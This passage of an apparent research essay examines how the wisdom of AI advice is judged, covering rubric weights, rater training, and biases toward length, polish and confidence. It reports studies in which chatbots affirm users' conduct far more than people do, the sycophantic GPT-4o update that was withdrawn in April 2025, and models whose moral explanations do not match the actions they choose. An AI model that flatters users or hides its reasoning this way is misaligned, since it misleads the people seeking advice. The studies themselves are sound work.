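The weights an answer earns can total between −2 and 7 points. A earns 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 point, and B earns 1 + 1 = 2. When the totals are rescaled so that −2 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 100, A scores 33 and B scores 44. A blank answer would score 22 because it avoids the one fault on the list.

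If the rubric gave the recommendation a weight of +3 and the assumption about money a weight of −1, A would score 44 and B would score 33. Even if every judge agreed on every yes and no in the table, the ranking would still depend on how much the rubric's writer values a clear recommendation. High agreement between judges is therefore not evidence that the weights are right.

A list of separate points also leaves out how they fit together. If a rubric gives credit for suggesting a two-week visit and for recommending that Joyce keep the business, an answer can earn both even if nobody could run the business while she is away. Two criteria that largely overlap, such as the children's grief and their need for stability, can count nearly the same point twice. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, A's assumption about money is a serious fault if Joyce is in debt but makes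 no difference if she is rich.

A panel of 53 philosophers is less likely than one research group to impose a single moral theory, because philosophers disagree about which one is correct. But they are all trained to analyse moral conflicts, and may list more principles and fewer practical concerns than a counsellor would. *MoReBench* also includes 150 examples that test whether models can reason within five named ethical theories. Because the theory is named, a reader who rejects utilitarianism knows how to interpret a high score for utilitarian reasoning.

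Researchers could test the criteria themselves by having two philosophers write separate rubrics for the same scenario and checking whether a set of answers ranks in the same order under both. They could also ask a nurse or an accountant what both rubrics missed.

### Three training policies

The first policy is not to train raters. This is cheap, and the ratings reflect what ordinary people mean by wisdom, including compassion if they think it matters. But each rater may apply a different standard. In the Google study of health advice, generalists agreed little more than they would have by chance until they received written guidelines.

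Under the second policy, researchers train raters only to avoid known rating errors, much as the Berlin group does in its first five hours. Raters learn to use the whole scale, to keep their standard steady from one answer to the next, to notice when they are rewarding someone for being like them, and to ignore length. The training doesn't define wisdom, but it isn't completely neutral, since it assumes that length doesn't make advice wise. That assumption is compatible with almost every theory of wisdom. Raters who value compassion will still disagree with raters who value knowledge, and their scores will differ as a result.

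The third policy is to train raters in a full theory. It suits researchers who want to measure an answer against a stated standard, find where it falls short, or check whether a new model has improved on the last one. The scores are a poor basis for a general claim about wisdom. This policy is also the worst choice if developers then train a chatbot on the scores, because the chatbot may learn to mention whatever scores well under the theory.

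For an overall wisdom rating, the second policy is the most sensible default. A separate panel trained in a theory of wisdom can then identify what is wrong with low-scoring answers. If researchers can run two such panels, they should train them in different theories, such as the Berlin group's and Ardelt's. If both panels prefer the same answer, that preference doesn't depend on one theory. If they disagree, researchers can report which answer rates higher under each theory.

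An experiment could test this recommendation. Researchers would randomly assign lay people to the three policies and have them score the same answers to Joyce. Some answers would be copies with a planted fault, such as a plan she cannot afford, and others would be copies with 200 words of padding. If training in a theory only teaches raters to agree with its authors, the third group would agree with one another most but would be no better than the second at marking down the faults and ignoring the padding. If the third group did better at both, the extra days of training would have taught them something about advice as well as about the theory.

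## Length, fluency and confidence as sources of error

If raters in such an experiment gave the padded copies higher scores, they would show a surface bias, which means that a feature of an answer affects its score even though the quality of the advice stays the same. Length, polished wording, a confident tone and agreement with the user can all have this effect. LLM judges are prone to surface biases too.

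### Why a correlation with length proves nothing

Longer answers often deserve higher scores. An adviser who asks about Joyce's savings, considers hiring a manager and explains how to test the plan needs more words than one who just tells her to keep the business. Suppose 100 extra words usually add considerations worth 0.3 points. Perfect raters, who ignore length, would then score answers 0.3 points higher for every extra 100 words. So would raters who noticed only a third of the extra quality but added 0.2 points for the length itself.

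Researchers can tell these raters apart by changing the length of the advice but not its content, as in the padded copies. They can also measure how good the advice is without asking anyone's opinion. That is rarely possible for advice to someone like Joyce, but it is easy for advice about a game, because the players' results show whether it helped.

### More suggestions, no more benefit

Levari, Gilbert and Wilson measured this in *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of studies with 8,693 people. In the main game, Word Scramble, players have 60 seconds to find as many words as they can in a grid of 16 letters. One hundred advisers played six rounds and wrote advice for future players. The researchers then randomly assigned another 2,085 people to play with or without advice. Those with advice played one round, read what a randomly chosen adviser had written, and played five more. The others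 played six rounds.

Advice from the best players raised scores no more than advice from other players. People who received the best players' advice thought it had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. The best players also believed that their own advice was the best. A study with darts had similar results.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* reports an attempt to find out why the best players' advice seemed better. Two assistants who did not know the hypotheses coded the advice for seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate, obvious and easy to act on it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice and how much they thought they had improved, but it was unrelated to how much they had actually improved. The best players' advice seemed better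 because they made more suggestions.

This study is valuable because it measures both the real and the apparent benefit of advice, which few studies do. But the link it found between the number of suggestions and ratings is correlational. The study did not test whether adding suggestions to the same advice raised its ratings, so some other feature of advice with many suggestions could explain the link. Advice that sounded authoritative or articulate was not consistently rated more helpful, so the study supports a bias towards more suggestions but not towards polish.

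The players may also have had too little time to use everything they read. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, notes that a long list of good suggestions might have helped them later. She also reports the researchers' distinction between advice on how to do something and advice on what to do. Joyce mostly needs the second kind. More suggestions might help her, because she has weeks to think and could end up choosing one of the extra options. The five-step list that GPT-4o wrote for the unemployed 31-year-old on Reddit is closer to the Word Scramble tips. It seems generous, but he may act on only one of the steps.

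### The halo effect

The Berlin group has different people score each criterion to guard against the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences their scores for the others. A rater who likes the warmth of Answer B, the long reply that gives Joyce no direction, might also give it a high score for reasoning. One bad quality can also lower the other scores.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs of the reverse effect. To check whether their paid raters were paying attention, they placed some AI answers under the wrong request. The raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, although being paired with the wrong request doesn't make an answer less true.

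The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which raters quickly form an overall opinion and then expect errors in an answer they think is bad. Some raters may instead have counted answering the wrong question as a factual error, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. That would be a misunderstanding of the criterion, but in either case the factual score partly reflected something other than facts.

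Correlations between ratings are weaker evidence of a halo effect. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a chatbot about moral dilemmas. Those who found LLMs more likeable and intelligent also tended to consider them more moral. A halo effect would produce this result, but so would general enthusiasm for AI or good experiences with chatbots that really were pleasant, clever and fair.

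### Was GPT-4 more moral or better written?

In the moral Turing test by Aharoni and colleagues, Americans preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to those of undergraduates. The study shows how hard it is to separate style from content. The researchers asked 68 students to explain in a few sentences why an act was or wasn't wrong. The ten acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers then paired the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first attempt.

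GPT-4's answers were originally much longer, so the researchers told it to be direct and stay under 600 characters. Its final answers were still 25 per cent longer than the students', averaging 405 characters compared with 324. The researchers chose not to cut them further because shorter answers would no longer have been typical of the model. They also corrected the grammar of both sets and removed phrases such as "In my opinion".

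For each pair of answers, the raters chose the better one on each of ten qualities or said they had no preference. On intelligence, they preferred GPT-4's answer in about three more pairs, on average, than they preferred the student's. GPT-4's average lead was about one pair on virtue, and it had no lead on compassion.

The researchers varied only who wrote the text. Length, vocabulary and reasoning all changed with the author, so the ratings can't show which of them mattered. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply published in the same journal, Scientific Reports, in November 2025, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. The texts about the robbery make this plausible. The student wrote that the robber had "hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 mentioned a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemn the harm to the victim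 and the robber's wish to pay for drugs, but GPT-4's version sounds more educated.

Two of Aharoni and colleagues' findings could suggest that raters responded to what GPT-4 said. Raters also agreed more with its evaluations, and its lead was larger for harmful acts than for breaches of etiquette, although its style was presumably much the same in both. But a halo effect could raise agreement too, and a formal style might make a writer seem intelligent without making them seem compassionate. The team concedes that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use a writer's choice of words to work out what the writer means.

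These ten pairs cannot settle the dispute. Researchers would have to rewrite the students' reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the students' style, then see whether the preference depended on the reasons or the style.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tried part of this with older models. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite another model's answers to moral dilemmas so that they were shorter, contained typing errors and resembled human examples. Seventy-seven new participants then read these alongside people's answers. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, earlier participants had agreed more with the models than with people. The new participants showed no preference.

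Garcia and colleagues suggest that the quality of the language probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. Their evidence is weak, because they rewrote only the answers of a model that had no significant lead to begin with, not those of the newer model that had a clear lead. Length and typing errors also did not predict whether participants agreed with an answer.

Participants in Garcia and colleagues' study used length and typing errors to guess who had written an answer, and they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. Polished writing can therefore lower a score if it makes a rater suspect a chatbot. The researchers asked all participants to identify the author and paid them for correct guesses, so raters who aren't looking for a chatbot may react differently.

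### Confident answers and missed mistakes

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave several language models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if it were unfamiliar. The tasks were to summarise news articles, describe products and answer practical questions, such as how to make sloe gin. One group of paid raters scored the answers' overall quality, and another looked for errors. The researchers then carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

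| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but raters reported the fewest in them. Raters reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many presumably didn't when an answer sounded confident.

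The researchers are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain why they contained fewer errors. But that doesn't explain why raters missed so many more errors in the assertive answers. The experiment used models from 2023, whose mistakes were probably easier to find than those of current models. Its main result still fits the newer experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which people could hardly tell how many of a persuader's claims were false.

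Answers that seemed more assertive received higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply sound more assertive, so this correlation, like one with length, doesn't show that assertiveness itself raised the scores. They also found that factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals to answer did. A developer who trained a chatbot on such scores could therefore make it more confident without making it more accurate. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

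In advice about life, the level of confidence changes what the advice claims. Answer A tells Joyce that a business closed in its first months "is hard to reopen". "May be hard to reopen" would be a weaker claim, and it might be the correct one. Advisers score higher on the Berlin criterion for uncertainty if they know the difference between the two. A rater who prefers the confident version whatever the evidence will mark advice down for acknowledging uncertainty, which is one of the things that make advice wise.

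Warmth has a less predictable effect. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Each person discussed personal stress for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm, using emojis and expressions of care, or formal and logical. The chatbot then recommended what to do in a moral dilemma.

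Tone alone had little effect on whether people thought the chatbot capable of moral judgment or feeling. But in dilemmas where nobody's life was at risk, they tended to trust the warm chatbot more. In life-and-death dilemmas, they credited the formal one with more moral judgment and feeling, particularly when it recommended accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. These were impressions of the chatbot rather than ratings of its advice, but if ratings of advice follow the same pattern, tone could raise scores in some dilemmas and lower them in others, yet show no effect on the average.

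### How length can outweigh quality

A logistic model shows how a modest bias can reverse a ranking. It converts the differences between two answers into the chance that a rater prefers one of them. Suppose that the better answer leads by one unit of quality, which has a weight of 1, and that raters give a weight of 0.5 to every extra 100 words. If the worse answer is 300 words longer, its net advantage is:

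> 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5

The chance that a rater prefers it is then:

> 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62

So raters choose the worse answer about 62 per cent of the time. The table gives the result for other differences in length.

| Extra words in the worse answer | Raters who prefer it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 300 | 62% |
| 500 | 82% |

These weights are invented, but the differences in length are realistic. Answer B is about 100 words longer than Answer A. In the second study by Kumar and colleagues, the model's own revisions of Reddit comments were almost 200 words longer than the versions based on professionals' suggestions. With the weights in this example, that difference would offset a full unit of quality.

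A majority vote makes the error more likely. If 101 raters with these weights chose independently between two answers that differed by 300 words, the majority would prefer the worse answer about 99 per cent of the time. A researcher who saw only the vote would be confident that the worse answer was better.

The model is too simple for very long answers. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

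### Correcting for style without losing quality

The most direct correction is to match the answers' lengths. Researchers can cap the length, as Aharoni and colleagues did at 600 characters, or compare only answers of similar length. A cap works well for Answer B, which could lose its first three sentences without losing any advice. But suppose a third answer recommended hiring a manager, explained what to look for in one and described how Joyce could end the arrangement. If it were cut to 73 words, the length of Answer A, it might keep the recommendation but lose everything that would help her carry it out. Padding Answer A to match the longer answer would make A worse too, because Joyce would have to search for the advice.

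Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes can adjust the rankings for style without changing the answers. Chatbot Arena has done this with a method called style control, which adds differences in length and formatting, such as headings and lists, to a logistic model of the votes. The model estimates how much each feature affects people's choices, and the leaderboard ranks the chatbots as if their answers had not differed in those features.

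But the votes contain no separate measure of quality. The perfect raters from the beginning of this section ignore length but give 0.3 points for the useful content in every extra 100 words. Longer answers would therefore win more often, and the statistical model could attribute the whole effect to bias. A chatbot that wrote 300 more useful words than its rivals would then lose 0.9 points it had earned. The adjustment can also miss biases, such as a preference for a confident tone, that a count of words and headings doesn't measure.

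Researchers could improve the estimate by adding answers of known quality, such as copies with a planted fault or with padding. If the padded copies win more often than the originals, the extra wins measure the bias, and researchers would only need to subtract them.

Another option is to have a language model rewrite all the answers in one style before anyone rates them. This removes differences in polish and tone, but it can change what raters think of the adviser. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), rewriting by language models made people's emails more formal and more empathetic, which probably helped reverse some decisions. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), rewriting made texts suggest a writer who was more agreeable but less inclined to feel concern for others or take their perspective.

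These findings differ on empathy, perhaps because one concerns the tone of emails and the other concerns traits predicted from texts. A loss of perspective-taking would be a serious problem for wisdom ratings, because it is important in most theories of wisdom. Rewriting could also repair an answer that deserved a low score, for instance by removing a contradiction that revealed poor reasoning. Someone should therefore list each answer's recommendations, reasons, warnings and expressions of doubt before it is rewritten, then check that the new version has the same ones.

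Researchers can also use several styles instead of one. They could write four versions of Answer A and four of Answer B (short and plain, short and polished, long and plain, long and polished) and show each rater only one version of each answer. Differences in scores between versions of the same answer would show how much length and polish affect the ratings. The average difference between A and B across all the versions would be a fairer comparison of the advice.

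This doesn't work for confidence, because a more confident version of A would make a stronger claim about Joyce's chances of reopening her business. Researchers should instead find out how often such businesses reopen, then test whether raters prefer the version that fits the evidence.

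## Preference for agreeable advice

A rater who ignores length and polish may still score an answer higher for taking the user's side. Sycophancy, or affirming the user more than the case supports, could therefore raise the ratings of advice without making it wiser. Experiments have produced conflicting results about how much people like sycophancy.

### Warmth, tact and justified agreement

Suppose Joyce writes that she has decided to sell her business and move in with her son, but hasn't told him yet. A sycophantic adviser replies that she obviously knows what her family needs and should trust her instincts. Nothing in her message supports this, since her son may not want her to move in.

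Warmth is a matter of tone. A warm adviser could tell Joyce how sorry they are about her son's troubles, then tell her not to sell anything until she has spoken to him. Tact is care in raising something unwelcome. A tactful adviser might ask Joyce whether moving in is the help her son would choose, which makes the same objection in a way she may find easier to accept. Justified agreement follows from the facts. If her son had begged her to come and the business was losing money every month, "Yes, sell it" could be the wisest answer, even though it is what Joyce wants to hear.

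An adviser can also contradict someone and still be sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". Raters who check only whether the adviser agrees will therefore miss some sycophancy. They also have to ask whether the facts support the reply, and whether the user would have got the opposite reply if they had wanted it.

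### How often models approve of users' conduct

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of texts. The first contained 3,027 general questions about personal problems, nearly all paired with a popular reply from Reddit. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

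According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The underlying figures are percentage points, although the wording suggests a relative increase. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the results for each model. On the general questions, people approved of the user's actions in 39 per cent of the replies that took a clear position, compared with an average of 87 per cent for the models. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 123 per cent.

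On the quarrels, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases and the forum never did, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The models approved of 47 per cent of the harmful actions, again counting only clear positions. The headline figure is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is about 49.

Most replies to the general questions took no clear position, so Cheng and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. The preprint's counts also allow a comparison of all the replies:

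| Replies to general questions | Approved | Disapproved | Neither clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Models (11 combined) | 25% | 3% | 72% |

Models approved about twice as often as people and hardly ever disapproved, which was the larger difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of this approval may have been justified. The quarrels are better evidence of sycophancy because outsiders had judged the writer to be in the wrong, although the outsiders could have been mistaken.

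*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* criticises using Reddit as the human standard because arguing is normal there. In its own experiment, people discussed how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, either with ChatGPT or with another participant. ChatGPT affirmed what the person was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. ChatGPT openly challenged the person in 0 per cent of conversations, and human advisers did so in 3 per cent. These human advisers, who were ordinary strangers, were much less critical than Reddit users.

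### More trust and more certainty

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. In one story, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. Participants read a reply that either defended or criticised the person, then rated the reply and said how they would feel and act in that person's place.

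In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's conduct as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

People who got the approving replies were more convinced they were in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a 7-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1 point in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the adviser more and were more willing to use it again.

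In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, half the replies had a warm, human-like tone and half a neutral one. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effect came from the replies' content. In the other experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants gave it higher ratings than those who thought it came from an AI, but approving replies swayed both groups about equally.

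The experiment with real conflicts doesn't show that people prefer bad advice. The researchers asked for conflicts in which a reasonable person could take either side, and the critical chatbot had to condemn the user whatever the details. Users who had behaved well were right to give it a low rating. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the approving chatbot made people surer of themselves, the critical one made them doubt themselves, or both.

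The imagined conflicts are better evidence because the critical replies to them matched the outsiders' judgment. If that judgment was right, participants rated the worse advice higher.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include a neutral chatbot.

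The study's 1,364 participants spent three weeks either discussing topics such as relationships and everyday habits with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or using no chatbot. Participants usually preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker (on a 7-point scale) among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The effect was small, and seems to have come partly from feeling understood rather than from believing that the chatbot knew more.

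### When extra agreement earns nothing

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary AI with objective, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions. Participants rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Its users were also more likely to lose confidence, though the evidence for this was less certain. But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary AI on respect, satisfaction or trust. Participants seem to have disliked getting less agreement than usual, but not to have preferred getting more.

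*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the largest experiment with evidence against a preference for sycophancy. In it, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing $3 with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much to save. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

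The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic one. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weak.

The ordinary chatbot also moved people away from their initial leanings. People with opposite leanings ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart when they decided alone, and about 0.81 apart after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the ordinary chatbot's effect, and 82 per cent expected it to push people further apart.

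Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things people have overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. In tasks without one, it made them more certain that they had chosen well, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign that participants found the conversation informative. But the people Cheng and colleagues studied also became more certain after flattery, so certainty alone isn't evidence that anyone learned something. Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement either, because someone's first leaning may have been right.

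### Sycophantic and trustworthy at once

In the donation experiment, people rated ChatGPT as more sycophantic than human advisers (by 0.63 standard deviations) and also more trustworthy (by 0.92). ChatGPT also wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from human advisers, and more often gave facts and reasons. Any of these differences could have raised trust, so the result doesn't show that people trusted ChatGPT because it agreed with them.

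People who found their adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative, both for human advisers (a correlation of −0.40) and for ChatGPT (−0.41). Agreement may make an adviser seem honest, but people may also be quicker to notice agreement from an adviser they already like.

The experiment also shows that sycophancy is hard to separate from good advice. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* attributes the change to the model accommodating the user's perspective. That could be sycophancy, but the Berlin criterion of value relativism also rewards advisers for taking account of what a person can afford and cares about.

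### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we look at which advisers people were comparing.

| Study | Less agreeable adviser | More agreeable adviser | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemns the user's conduct | Defends it | More agreeable |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Objective version | Ordinary AI | More agreeable |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Ordinary AI | Sycophantic versions | No significant difference |
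| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot that backs the user's leaning | Less agreeable |

People may like agreement up to roughly the level that ordinary chatbots already provide, and then stop caring or get annoyed. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar. The three-week study is harder to reconcile with this idea because its sycophantic chatbot had an advantage over a neutral one, though a neutral chatbot may be less agreeable than an ordinary one.

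The tasks also differed. Being told to save more does little harm to someone's self-image, but they may have to think less of themselves if told that they treated their sister badly. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks involved matters such as sharing a few dollars, and no participant had to defend how they had already treated a friend.

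Stakes may matter too. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had real payoffs, so participants had a reason to value a chatbot that helped them choose well. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments lost nothing by preferring the flattering reply. In real life they might lose a friend, but only after they had given their rating.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices. In the donation experiment, participants' opinions of the two kinds of adviser differed greatly, but their donations did not. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a third kind of evidence, a survey of what people say they want from chatbots in general. Respondents said they wanted more challenge and correction, but someone can sincerely want that and still give a low score to an answer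 that corrects them.

To find out which explanation matters most, researchers could have people discuss their own conflicts with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one and one that judges each case on its merits. They could ask for ratings immediately and again a few months later, when participants would know whether they were still speaking to the other person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

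In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI later said that a small trial had suggested users liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company decided to release it based on the users' response. It had also begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which it concluded may have weakened the safeguards against sycophancy.

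The experts were right, but the case doesn't show that users can't recognise sycophancy, since the public backlash came largely from users. People in the trial presumably judged the model by their own conversations. After the release, users could also see it praise other people's bad ideas, which made it easier to tell that its praise for their own ideas meant little.

Withdrawing the update did not solve the problem either. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update, and it approved of the user's actions in 91 per cent of its clear replies to general questions.

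### Whether third parties escape the bias

Third-party raters aren't defending their own conduct, so they should be harder to flatter than the advice-seeker. Members of the Reddit forum, for example, read only one side's account of each quarrel, yet could still decide against the person who wrote it. But the researchers selected only posts that had received that verdict, so the sample can't show how often outsiders are fair. Outsiders can also be too harsh, because they lose nothing by condemning a stranger.

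Researchers may weaken this advantage when they ask raters to imagine themselves in the advice-seeker's place, as Meincke and colleagues did. Cheng and colleagues gave the same instruction to participants who read about imagined conflicts, and these participants preferred the approving replies at least as strongly as people discussing their own conflicts did. They had taken on the advice-seeker's wish to be right without her knowledge of the facts. The researchers would have needed another group that read the same replies as outsiders to find out whether the instruction caused this preference.

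Third parties may also prefer advice that matches their own opinions. A rater who believes that mothers should put family first may favor an answer recommending that Joyce move to her son's house, whatever Joyce wants. Suppose seven raters out of ten think Joyce should keep the business, the other three think she should move, and each gives one extra point to the answer they agree with. The answer recommending that she keep the business gains 0.7 points on average, and the answer recommending the move gains 0.3. This gap of 0.4 points is smaller than the full point that Joyce's own bias could have created, but it comes entirely from who is on the panel.

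Researchers can measure this bias by asking raters what they would advise before showing them any answers. They can then average the scores separately for each side and give both sides equal weight, which would remove the gap in this example. But seven raters may favour keeping the business because it is the better choice, and equal weighting ignores that evidence. Reporting the two sides' averages separately is safer. An answer that scores well even among people who would have advised the opposite probably has some merit besides agreement.

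Researchers can also check whether the advice changes with the advice-seeker's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with their chatbots by sending two opening messages for each task, one for each leaning. Researchers could do the same with Joyce's letter and show raters both replies side by side. The recommendations may reasonably differ, because what Joyce wants is relevant to what she should do. But if the reply mentions the risk of closing a new business only when she already wants to keep it, the chatbot is choosing its facts to please her.

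## Answers that present many perspectives

Raters may find a chatbot fair as well as wise when it gives the case for and against every option, because it is at least not choosing its facts to please the user. Most theories of wisdom include balance, but it is also one of the easiest parts of wisdom to imitate.

### Balance in theories of wisdom

Sternberg's theory is the most explicit about balance. In his view, a wise person weighs her own interests against other people's, short-term plans against long-term ones, and adapting to a situation against changing it. For example, Joyce could adapt to her son's household or persuade him to move closer to her.

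In *Wisdom, bias, and balance*, Brienza, Kung and colleagues argue that theories of wisdom that otherwise differ, including those of Baltes and Ardelt, share an emphasis on balancing interests. Grossmann, a co-author, scores people's reasoning on whether they admit the limits of their knowledge, consider other people's points of view, expect things to change, see several possible outcomes and look for a compromise. These habits suit problems like Joyce's, in which facts are missing, the goal is unclear and one good has to give way to another.

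In these theories, people balance considerations to reach a judgment. Sternberg wrote that whether thinking is wise depends on how well the solution fits the situation. A person who always gave family and work equal weight would be ignoring the situation.

People can also seem balanced without being balanced. In research with 4,463 people, Brienza and colleagues compared general wisdom questionnaires with one about how people had reasoned in a specific difficult situation. Scores on the specific questionnaire rose with measures of balance, such as balance between cooperating and protecting oneself, while scores on the general questionnaires were unrelated or negatively related to such measures. Both kinds of questionnaire rely on self-reports, so this is only modest evidence that people who describe themselves as balanced may not be.

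### Why balance is easy to imitate

Anyone can list two sides of a problem without knowing which matters more. If Joyce had written about a job abroad and a sick sister instead, Answer B would still fit with a few nouns changed.

Language models often present many perspectives. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often began by saying that moral dilemmas have no universally accepted solution, that they had no personal preferences and that context might change the judgment. They also recognised famous dilemmas and summarised the usual controversies before choosing, so a familiar case may test their memory more than their judgment. The Berlin group published Joyce's problem in 1994, so it may be familiar too.

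*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all their moral explanations used the language of the most mature stages of moral development, whatever the dilemma. In some models, the explanation did not match the action chosen. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and attributes it to training, but acknowledges that its evidence for the cause is only correlational. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the wider problem that a model can copy the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Haas and colleagues named this the facsimile problem.

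### What makes balance indiscriminate

Indiscriminate balance means giving several views similar weight whether or not the case calls for it. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about human rights, uses an LLM judge to classify how an answer treats an opposing view: giving it equal weight, mentioning but minimising it, hinting at it, or strongly refuting it. Only the first three count as hedging. The distinction is useful for advice because an adviser can mention a view without giving it weight. For example, an adviser can tell Joyce that some people would sell the business, then explain why she shouldn't.

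A single even-handed answer can't show that an adviser is indiscriminate, because the sides may be equally strong in that case. The fault appears only when the adviser also gives an even-handed answer in a case where one side is stronger. Three other reasons for not taking sides are easy to confuse with this fault.

An adviser may have good reason to be uncertain. If nobody knows whether Joyce's son wants her to move in, the adviser should say so, and should give more definite advice once the son has answered.

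An adviser who serves the whole public may have a duty to stay neutral on contested political questions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. This standard is reasonable if Joyce asks whether the state should pay for child care, but it would be terrible for advising a woman whose husband beats her, because his approval would count as much as hers.

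An adviser may also respect the advice-seeker's right to choose. They can do this and still give a view, for example by telling Joyce, "I would keep the business, but it's your decision." Answer B leaves the decision to her but doesn't help her make it.

### Scoring Joyce's answers on the Berlin criteria

The scores below are estimates based on the Berlin manual's descriptions of 1, 4 and 7 points. Trained raters might well differ by a point or two.

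| Criterion | A | B | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge of life | 3 | 4 | B raises more themes, such as privacy and money between relatives, but neither explores any in depth |
| Procedural knowledge | 4 | 3 | A proposes a trial and a reason to reconsider, while B's only steps are to talk and reflect |
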